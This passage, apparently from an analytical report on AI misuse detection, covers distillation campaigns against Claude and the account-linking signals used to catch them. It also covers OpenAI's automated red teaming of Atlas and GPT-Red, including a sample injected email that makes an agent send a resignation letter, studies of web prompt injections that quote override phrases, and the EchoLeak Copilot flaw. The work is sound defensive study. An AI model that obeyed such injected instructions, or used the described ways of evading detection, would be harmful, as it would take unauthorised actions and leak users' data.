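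Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It does not say what first alerted it to the group or how long the group had been active by then. It also doesn't say what first alerted it in the report's other cyber cases. Readers therefore can't tell whether the classifiers caught these groups early or an outside tip exposed them late, which is among the most useful things to know about a monitoring system.

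The report says that only one of its misuse cases, an instance of illicit distillation, involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. That is encouraging, but the report covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected and chose to describe. The company says it picked the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical.

### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's recent reports are mostly about influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation, and no cyberattacks. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre whose staff in Latin America apparently did not know who they were working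 for.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that OpenAI rated the Russian operation's impact as Category 5, the highest rating it had yet given an operation it disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Such reports give investigators an unusual view of an operation's plans, but they are weak evidence of its success because their writers have good reason to impress their superiors.

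OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, covers incidents and trends across the industry, including misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. According to CyberInsider, the September edition combined detections on Google's own platforms with its tracking of hostile groups and with investigations by Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations that have been hacked. Mandiant can examine victims' computers, so Google can sometimes see the damage from an attack as well as the preparation for it. In one case from that edition, a criminal used several AI agents to build and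 launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

SecurityBrief US reports that in some of these cases Google disabled the accounts involved and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, a news story for The Hill, says that the November edition puts the threat at "Stage 5", meaning that AI has carried out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google promoted its own security products alongside that warning, and this commercial interest is a reason to want evidence for the finding, though it does not make the finding wrong.

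The three companies' figures can't be combined because Guru and colleagues count accounts, OpenAI counts operations and Google describes incidents. One operation may use dozens of accounts at several companies. OpenAI might report more operations than Anthropic in a given year because it has more hostile users, better detectors or more staff writing reports.

All three publish conclusions and selected examples but keep most of the underlying conversations and logs private. They have good reasons for this, since the records contain victims' data and a full description of how investigators caught someone would help the next attacker avoid detection. But outsiders can't check whether an investigator misread an account's activity, or whether the omitted cases would have changed the conclusions.

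Influence operations are easier to corroborate than intrusions because they leave public websites and posts, while intrusions happen on private networks and the reports rarely name the victims. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the Central African radio operation. Among the intrusions, GTG-20006 has some corroboration, because Microsoft had described the same method of theft through hotel internet connections two months before Anthropic's report. Press coverage is usually weaker support. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for example, takes its details of the cyber cases from Anthropic.

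An independent auditor could check much of the 832-account study without publishing any conversations. The auditor would draw a random sample from all the accounts banned for cyber activity that year, including those the study left out, and score their risk without knowing which half of the year each account came from. If the share at medium risk or higher still rose sharply, selective documentation would be a less likely explanation for the rise. To separate a change in attackers from a change in detection, the auditor would also need to run the same detector over traffic from both halves of the year, which is possible only if the provider has kept it.

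## Detecting the mass copying of a model through its interface

A rival firm can copy a model by asking it millions of harmless questions and training its own model on the answers. An investigator who opened one of these conversations might see only a request for help with a statistics problem, so the provider has to look for the copying in the combined traffic of many accounts.

The technique is called distillation. A developer gives tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and records its answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to be more likely to produce the same answers. The reasoning the teacher writes before an answer is especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

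Distillation is often legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google offers distillation to its cloud customers. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without permission, usually through fake accounts opened with stolen cards or access keys. A student who trains a small model on 500 of Claude's answers might break the terms of service but would not meet this definition.

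### The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

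In June, Anthropic described a larger campaign in a letter to US senators. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the letter described 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, made through about 25,000 fake accounts linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had raised the figure considerably and added other firms. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the number of days.

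| Firm | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total was almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax in September but gave no new totals for them.

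These figures can't show how fast the copying grew. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, and Anthropic improved its detection during the year, so part of the increase may be copying that it would previously have missed. Anthropic does not say how many of the exchanges each firm used in training. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build their software for developing models, so some of the activity had another purpose.

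### Why limits on single accounts fail

An obvious defence is to limit how many requests each account can make. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 a day per account if the traffic was spread evenly. Nobody types that many questions in a day, but a developer using a coding agent could reach that number with about 17 tasks of 50 steps each, because the agent sends a new request for every step.

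Moonshot's accounts were even less conspicuous. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. If they were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which is less than many people send a chatbot in a morning.

Tighter limits on each account would not have helped much. At 500 requests a day, the Alibaba operators would have needed 6,000 accounts to maintain their peak. Even at five requests a day, which would ruin the service for ordinary customers, Moonshot would have needed 6,000 accounts, only 620 more than it had. More accounts were available, since Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 at once.

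Anthropic has not published how the traffic was distributed among the accounts. If a tenth of the Alibaba accounts carried nine tenths of the peak traffic, those 350 accounts would have averaged about 7,700 requests a day, and a limit could have caught them. The limit would probably have worked only until the operators spread the load more evenly. Limits are still useful because they make an operator acquire more accounts, and each new account is another chance to make a mistake that links it to the rest.

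### Signals that link accounts

The provider therefore looks for accounts that the same party may control. Payment records can be strong evidence, since strangers rarely share a card. Network addresses are weaker evidence, because everyone in an office or on the same VPN may appear to share one. In DeepSeek's February campaign, accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent traffic at coordinated times.

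Prompts shared across accounts are another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. Hashes can find exact copies, such as the fixed block of text that Alibaba's software added to each request, and embeddings can find reworded prompts.

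Timing can link accounts even when their prompts differ. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch is useful evidence only when it happens across a group of accounts already linked by other signals.

A ban can reveal further accounts. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. For example, if a banned pool had been making a million requests a day, and 4,000 previously quiet accounts start sending the same prompts at about the same total rate, the provider has good reason to investigate them. It can make this comparison only if it kept enough records from before the ban.

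Weak signals are stronger evidence when combined, but a large service will still produce many coincidences. Suppose one in 1,000 pairs of unrelated accounts shares a network address and one in 10,000 uses nearly the same prompt. If these events are independent, one pair in 10 million will match on both. A service with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs, so about 500 unrelated pairs would match. A group of several hundred accounts that all match one another is much harder to explain by chance.

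Even then, the coordination the provider has found is not necessarily copying. A company with 500 employees may pay with one card, connect through one network and give everyone the same prompt template. Reseller networks also mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that assigned a whole network to one firm would attribute other firms' requests to it.

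A firm can copy a model without controlling any of the accounts that query it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' conversations with Claude. The provider would have seen genuine questions from real users. Providers also have trouble linking related traffic that comes through other companies' clouds. On Amazon Bedrock, for instance, Anthropic can't see customers' prompts, so AWS would have to find the pattern of copying or share enough data for someone else to find it.

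### Blocking requests, banning networks and hiding the reasoning

Anthropic has built classifiers for extraction attempts, including requests designed to make Claude write out its reasoning. When it is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts before acting, so that it can ban them all at once instead of one by one. However, the copying may continue while investigators work out who belongs to the network.

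Anthropic may require identity verification when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes fraudsters exploited most often. Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive, but they don't help when a real customer sends requests through an intermediary that secretly saves the answers.

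Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so a student model can be trained on the conclusions and main steps but not on much of the detailed working. Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 it stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation on which that reasoning depended. These protections also make it harder for honest developers to find out why the model made a mistake.

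There is little published evidence that these responses work. Anthropic gives no detection rate, false positive rate or measurement of how much worse a student model becomes when it learns from summaries. The most informative case is Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's skill at cybersecurity tasks. Fable's safeguards reduced the value of what Zhipu obtained, and Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered those less protected.

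### Customers whose requests went to Claude without their knowledge

Moonshot's almost 300,000 requests were unusual because its own customers had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded them to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and later sent them to Claude to produce training data, but Anthropic found no sign that those users received Claude's answers.

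Relaying genuine customers' prompts makes copying harder to detect because the prompts cover all kinds of subjects, arrive at irregular times and vary in wording. The repeated prompts that reveal an ordinary copying campaign may be missing, so the provider has to rely more on payment and network data.

The customers' data therefore reached companies they had not chosen to deal with. One engineer who thought he was using Kimi revealed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek relayed material that exposed credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi's traffic contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages, though Anthropic had no indication that it included data on people in the United States.

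If a customer in this position asked Moonshot to delete a conversation, Anthropic and the reseller network in between could still have copies. Changing a password at one supplier would not remove the old one from the others, so anyone who put live credentials into an affected service should replace them. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relaying. Anthropic's investigation exposed these customers further, because staff examined some of their requests and published descriptions of what they were doing, though without naming them.

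Customers could check for relaying with the fingerprint tests described earlier, but they would have to send the test questions through the same tool they use for work. A test sent directly to DeepSeek's interface might reach the real DeepSeek model even if requests from a coding tool went to Claude.

### How far outsiders can check the accusations

In February, Anthropic said that it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata (the technical details attached to each request), shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. Metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans. The metadata is fairly strong evidence if the records are genuine. The timing would be weak evidence alone, because AI companies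 release models so often that many dates would fit.

The September report gives much more detail about what the firms did than about how Anthropic identified them. For example, Anthropic says MiniMax uses a shell company to run a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that MiniMax set up the service to collect exchanges. That inference is plausible, but it depends on the ownership link, because an independent reseller might sell only those two brands if customers wanted them. Anthropic publishes no documents to support the link.

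Outsiders can check release dates and product plans, but not the accounts, payments or metadata. A Kimi customer who saved answers from the period could test the relaying claim without relying on Anthropic's records by comparing those answers with Claude's. Similar wording in a newly trained model would be weaker evidence, because the public web contains a lot of text written by Claude.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that the agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them. Anthropic's September report names the same firms except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and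 SenseTime. The overlap may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on them.

The two accounts also differ about Fable. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled. Anthropic describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. The agencies may have had evidence from another source, or one account may be wrong or incomplete.

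In a February memo to a US House committee, quoted by The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. It added that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. The memo supports Anthropic's case against DeepSeek, but it does not confirm Anthropic's numbers or its claims about the other firms.

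The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed attempts to copy Gemini to companies and researchers around the world, but named none of them. Its main example was a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. At their peak rate, Alibaba's operators would have sent that many in about 50 minutes. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. It also says that distillation does not usually put ordinary users at risk, which is true of simple copying but not of the relaying that Anthropic later described.

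None of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment, but a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the United States of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In June, Tian Feng said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Both articles appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

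The charge of a double standard has some merit. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations for training on their work without permission. But the argument that distillation is common does not address the allegations about fake accounts, stolen cards and customers' data. A firm could be innocent of those, but it would need to dispute the evidence, and neither side has published the underlying records.

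Anthropic has a commercial interest because it competes with the firms it accuses. It also supports American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and in February it used the campaigns to argue for them. It wrote that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Someone would have to test this by training the same student model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results, since the number of exchanges can't establish it. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report does not include the experiments. The evidence for large-scale unauthorised access is therefore considerably better than the evidence for how much the access helped.

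### The cost to heavy users and researchers

Heavy legitimate use can look like distillation. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, the warning signs in the joint advisory include traffic on the scale of a large business and new accounts that immediately run at maximum use. A start-up that launches a popular product on Claude may show both signs on its first day.

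Researchers are even easier to mistake for distillers. To measure a model's skill at mathematics, they may send thousands of similarly worded problems and save every answer. Researchers who test whether a provider has secretly changed its model repeat the same prompts for months, and may avoid identifying themselves so that the provider can't give them special treatment. Banning their accounts would also remove an outside check on the provider.

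Few customers are firms trying to copy the model, so even an accurate detector can flag many innocent ones. The harm to them depends on how the provider responds. An identity check is a nuisance, and may be worse for someone with a good reason to stay anonymous. A ban can stop a small company's product from working, but the company at least knows about it and can appeal.

The agencies also advised providers to alter their answers subtly for suspected distillers without telling them, but to inform legitimate researchers. Customers could not appeal against a measure they did not know about. The argument for secrecy is that an attacker can tell from an open block which accounts the provider has found. The Next Web objects that each mistake would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. A researcher whom the provider had failed to recognise might also publish a low score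 for the model that was caused by the altered answers.

Covert changes may also be least effective against the largest campaigns. An operator with 5,000 accounts can send the same question through several of them and compare the answers, while an honest customer with one account cannot make this check. Google says it uses real-time defences that can reduce the performance of student models, but it does not explain how they change the answers or how often they affect other customers. Summarised reasoning avoids this problem because every user gets the same kind of output and knows it is a summary.

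## OpenAI's automated search for attacks on its Atlas browser agent

Classifiers and investigators can only catch attacks that someone has already tried. A provider can also attack its own product before others do and fix the weaknesses it finds. Firms call this automated red teaming when a program carries out the attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI described such a program for ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, launched two months earlier.

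### Why a browser agent is exposed

In agent mode, Atlas viewed web pages, clicked and typed as its user would, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists places where the agent could encounter hostile instructions, including emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page. If the agent obeyed such instructions, it could do almost anything the user could do in a browser, such as forward private messages, send money or delete files.

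Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority to do something that person isn't authorized to do. Programmers can usually fix ordinary confused deputies, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they don't separate instructions from data.

### How the search works

OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections. It used reinforcement learning and rewarded injections that made the Atlas agent do something harmful. Each attempt has five steps:

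1. The attacker model drafts an injection with a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email.
2. It submits the draft to a simulator, which runs the target agent as if the agent had come across that text during a task.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and runs the simulation again, usually several times.
5. It commits to a final attack, and the result feeds into its training.

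The record in step 3 is much more useful than a bare "failed". It might show that the agent read the email but ignored its instruction as unrelated to the user's request, which indicates what the attacker needs to change. Outsiders can't see this reasoning because OpenAI does not disclose it.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because a harmful task may take many steps, and only the last one shows whether the attack worked. Most earlier automated red teaming found simpler failures, such as a model printing a certain phrase or calling one tool by mistake. Earlier automated attackers also often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. The Atlas attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. According to OpenAI, it also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's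 human red teaming or in outside reports.

In one example OpenAI published, an attacker puts a malicious email in a user's inbox, telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the email, treats it as a genuine instruction and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

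### From a finding to a repair

When the attacker finds a new kind of successful injection, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently work. The agent learns to ignore the hostile instruction and continue with the user's task. By the time OpenAI described the system, it had already released a new version of the agent's model, trained this way, to all Atlas users.

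OpenAI also uses the record of each successful attack to improve the software around the model, including monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. In the resignation case, the record would show the agent switching from drafting a reply to sending a letter to the chief executive. A firm could respond with a rule that holds any email the user did not ask for.

Atlas was already supposed to ask for confirmation before some important actions, including sending an email. OpenAI does not say whether this step was active in the demonstration. If it was, the attack defeated the safeguard as well as the model, but if it was off, a real user might have been able to stop the letter.

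OpenAI also looks for attacks by real adversaries across its services and feeds them into the same loop, reproducing the techniques and using the results to change its defences. For example, if a trace showed that hidden text on a recipe site had sent an agent to a fraudulent shop, OpenAI could test the same technique on many other pages and train the agent against the attacks that worked, whereas blocking the site would stop only that one attack.

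The last step is to retest by letting the attacker search again against the updated agent. OpenAI says it continuously trains new agents against its best attacker, which amounts to repeated retesting. But it published no success rates from before or after the December update, so readers can't tell whether the update stopped nearly all of the new attacks or only a few, or how often the resignation email worked.

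### What OpenAI measured in 2026

A successor to the Atlas attacker brought better measurements. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learn together. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds. The defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and finishing their original tasks, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which helps with the earlier problem of repetitive attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

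OpenAI had GPT-Red and human red teamers attack GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, in scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13 per cent. A program can try many more variations than a person, so the gap may partly reflect the number of attempts rather than skill. Those extra attempts are still much of the program's value to a firm that wants to find weaknesses.

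OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The table combines results from the GPT-Red announcement and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Lower numbers are better.

| Attacks that succeeded | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks, found by an early GPT-Red | 95% or more (GPT-5.1) | Under 10% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
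| Direct injections, OpenAI's test | 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.01% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Indirect injections, OpenAI's test | 3.77% (apparently GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Indirect injections, Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |

In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's or OpenAI's instructions. An indirect injection arrives in outside content, such as the resignation email. The very low figures for direct injections are therefore of little use in judging a browser agent's security. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also highlighted the higher success rates of attacks through tools and outside content.

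The two tests of indirect injection give different estimates of how much Astra improved. On OpenAI's test, failures fell by a factor of 18. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests and recorded whether at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, its results would correspond to an attack success rate of about 2.1 per cent per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 per cent for Astra, a fall by a factor of 3.5. This conversion is rough because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two tests.

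A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker that it used in its own test. OpenAI has measured GPT-Red's success in situations kept out of training, but those results show only that the defences work in new settings, not that they work against a different attacker. Gray Swan may also have selected unusually difficult attacks. Its contests ended months before Astra's release, so an attacker who practised on Astra itself might succeed more than 8.5 per cent of the time.

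OpenAI used a stricter design for its jailbreak tests, taking half the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. It also reran old jailbreaks on Astra to check that earlier fixes still worked, then searched for new ones with its latest attackers.

These results show that automated attack and retraining can make models much harder to hijack, but they concern later models and a stronger attacker, so they don't measure how much the December 2025 update helped Atlas.

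### Google's tests of Gemini

Google runs a similar cycle for Gemini in Workspace, its office software, but relies less on a single attacker. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes four sources of attacks: human red teams, automated red teams, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. The automated system generates hostile text, observes the result and revises the text. Staff reproduce each new attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, classify it and assign it to a team.

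Google then generates many variations of each attack and uses some for training and others for testing. This shows whether a defence has memorised exact wording. It does not show how the defence would handle an unrelated attack, because the training and test examples are variations of the same original attacks.

Google can make some repairs before retraining anything. It can change a central policy to require confirmation, clean up a suspicious link or stop one tool from passing data to another. It can also block a specific text pattern, which won't stop an attacker who rephrases but can give engineers time to retrain a classifier.

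Google measures how well a repair works by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with the new defence switched on and then off. In a hypothetical test where 40 of 1,000 attacks succeeded without the defence and 10 with it, the defence would have stopped three quarters of the attacks that previously worked. Google does not publish its actual figures. Gavish says that training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but the only percentage he gives is a 75 per cent boost to synthetic data generation. Google's published method for checking repairs is clearer than the one OpenAI described for Atlas, but OpenAI has since published far more results.

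### Injections found on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how common real attacks are on the web, which red teaming can't show. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 suspicious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they found 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses.

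Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied more examples, bringing the total to 15,387. An injection can have several purposes, so the numbers below add up to more than this total.

| Purpose | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system | 8,894 | Return a long list of random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not use this page for training |
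| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word if you are an AI |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore your instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Site operators had placed 78 per cent of the injections on their own sites, and many seem to have wanted to keep AI crawlers away. Fewer than one in 1,000 injections tried to steal data. Another 48 promoted job candidates, like the hidden sentence in a CV described at the start. About 70 per cent of all injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

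Most of the injections were also crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the total. When Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, the injections succeeded up to 8 per cent of the time against smaller models that received pages as plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent, presumably because the structure marked the instruction as part of a hidden comment or a header. A developer can therefore reduce the risk somewhat by changing how an agent receives a page, without retraining the model.

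Google also searched Common Crawl for known injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a page designed to trap AI readers in an endless stream of text. A few injections were attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, but most of these were simple experiments. Google saw little use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

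Malicious cases in Google's scans rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66, which could easily be chance, or from 5,000 to 6,600. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

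These scans may miss the most dangerous attacks. Common Crawl excludes private email, documents behind a login and most social media, so it could not contain the resignation email. A search for known phrases also misses injections that avoid them, and a trained attacker has good reason to avoid them. The data, from early 2026 at the latest, show that most injections on the open web were crude at that time, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks on people who use agents.

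### Can inside access keep a defender ahead?

OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers through its access to its models, its knowledge of their defences and its computing power. GPT-Red's large lead over human red teamers supports that hope. OpenAI can also run its automated attacker before it releases a model, and it keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it.

An OpenAI experiment suggests that inside access is less essential than it sounds. GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, built by the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red received a description of the system and could see the tool calls of a simulated copy. After practising on the copy, it made the real machine cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider who could build a good copy of a product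 might practise the same way, although few could afford as much training.

The search also covers only what its designers include. Each of GPT-Red's training scenarios specifies which text the attacker controls, such as an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as success. If success means getting the agent to take a harmful action, the attacker gets no reward for making it put false bank details in a summary, even though this could cost the user a lot of money.

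Outsiders have also found attacks on OpenAI's products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their safeguards. LayerX notified the makers between October 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI fixed Atlas, according to *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026). OpenAI's attacker may have found the same weakness, but OpenAI has not published a list of the attacker's discoveries that would show whether it did.

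A very low average failure rate can hide a serious weakness. Astra's 0.21 per cent could mean that every attack works about once in 500 attempts, or that about one attack in 500 works every time. The second case is much worse, because a criminal who finds that attack can send it to thousands of people. Firms should therefore also report the success rate of the best attack they found and how long it took to find.

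OpenAI agrees with David C that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who argued that red teaming can catch "obvious failures" but doesn't change the underlying problem. The 2026 results show that he underestimated what red teaming can catch, since GPT-Red found many attacks that people had missed. He is still right about the underlying problem, because retraining has made attacks rarer but has not removed the weakness.

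How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. David C says that language models may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. One failure in 500 may be acceptable if a person reads every draft before it goes out, but probably not if the agent approves bank transfers unattended.

### Defences since Atlas closed

OpenAI shut down Atlas on 9 August 2026 and moved its agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026). It also moved some features into a Google Chrome extension (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026). The agents still read untrusted pages, so the risk of attack remains.

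OpenAI's current agents receive a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to ask the user before acting. OpenAI tested it on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. It cut Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, but Astra's rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it.

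Those tasks mainly measured the agents' own mistakes, so the policy may help less against a deliberate injection. The model also reads the policy as text, so hostile text might cause the model to ignore it. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software, like the policy software that held Maya's email. An injection can't make such a program ignore its rule, but it may still mislead the user into approving the action.

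OpenAI has added a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people who want more protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, explains that it turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research, which leaves an injection fewer ways to send stolen data out. Users also lose much of what made Atlas useful. Flaws in the software that enforces Lockdown Mode can still let attackers bypass it. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that outside researchers had used HTML pop-ups to do this and reach a user's entire chat history. OpenAI has since patched the flaw.

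## From outside report to repair: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Providers also learn of weaknesses from outsiders who report them privately. In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. An outsider could have stolen a company's internal data by sending an employee a single email.

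### What an attacker could have taken

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open and adds what it finds to the prompt. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, reports that the attack could expose anything in that prompt, including earlier chat messages and retrieved documents. The attack did not open the company's whole archive, but the attacker could use the email to instruct the model to pick out the most sensitive item in the prompt.

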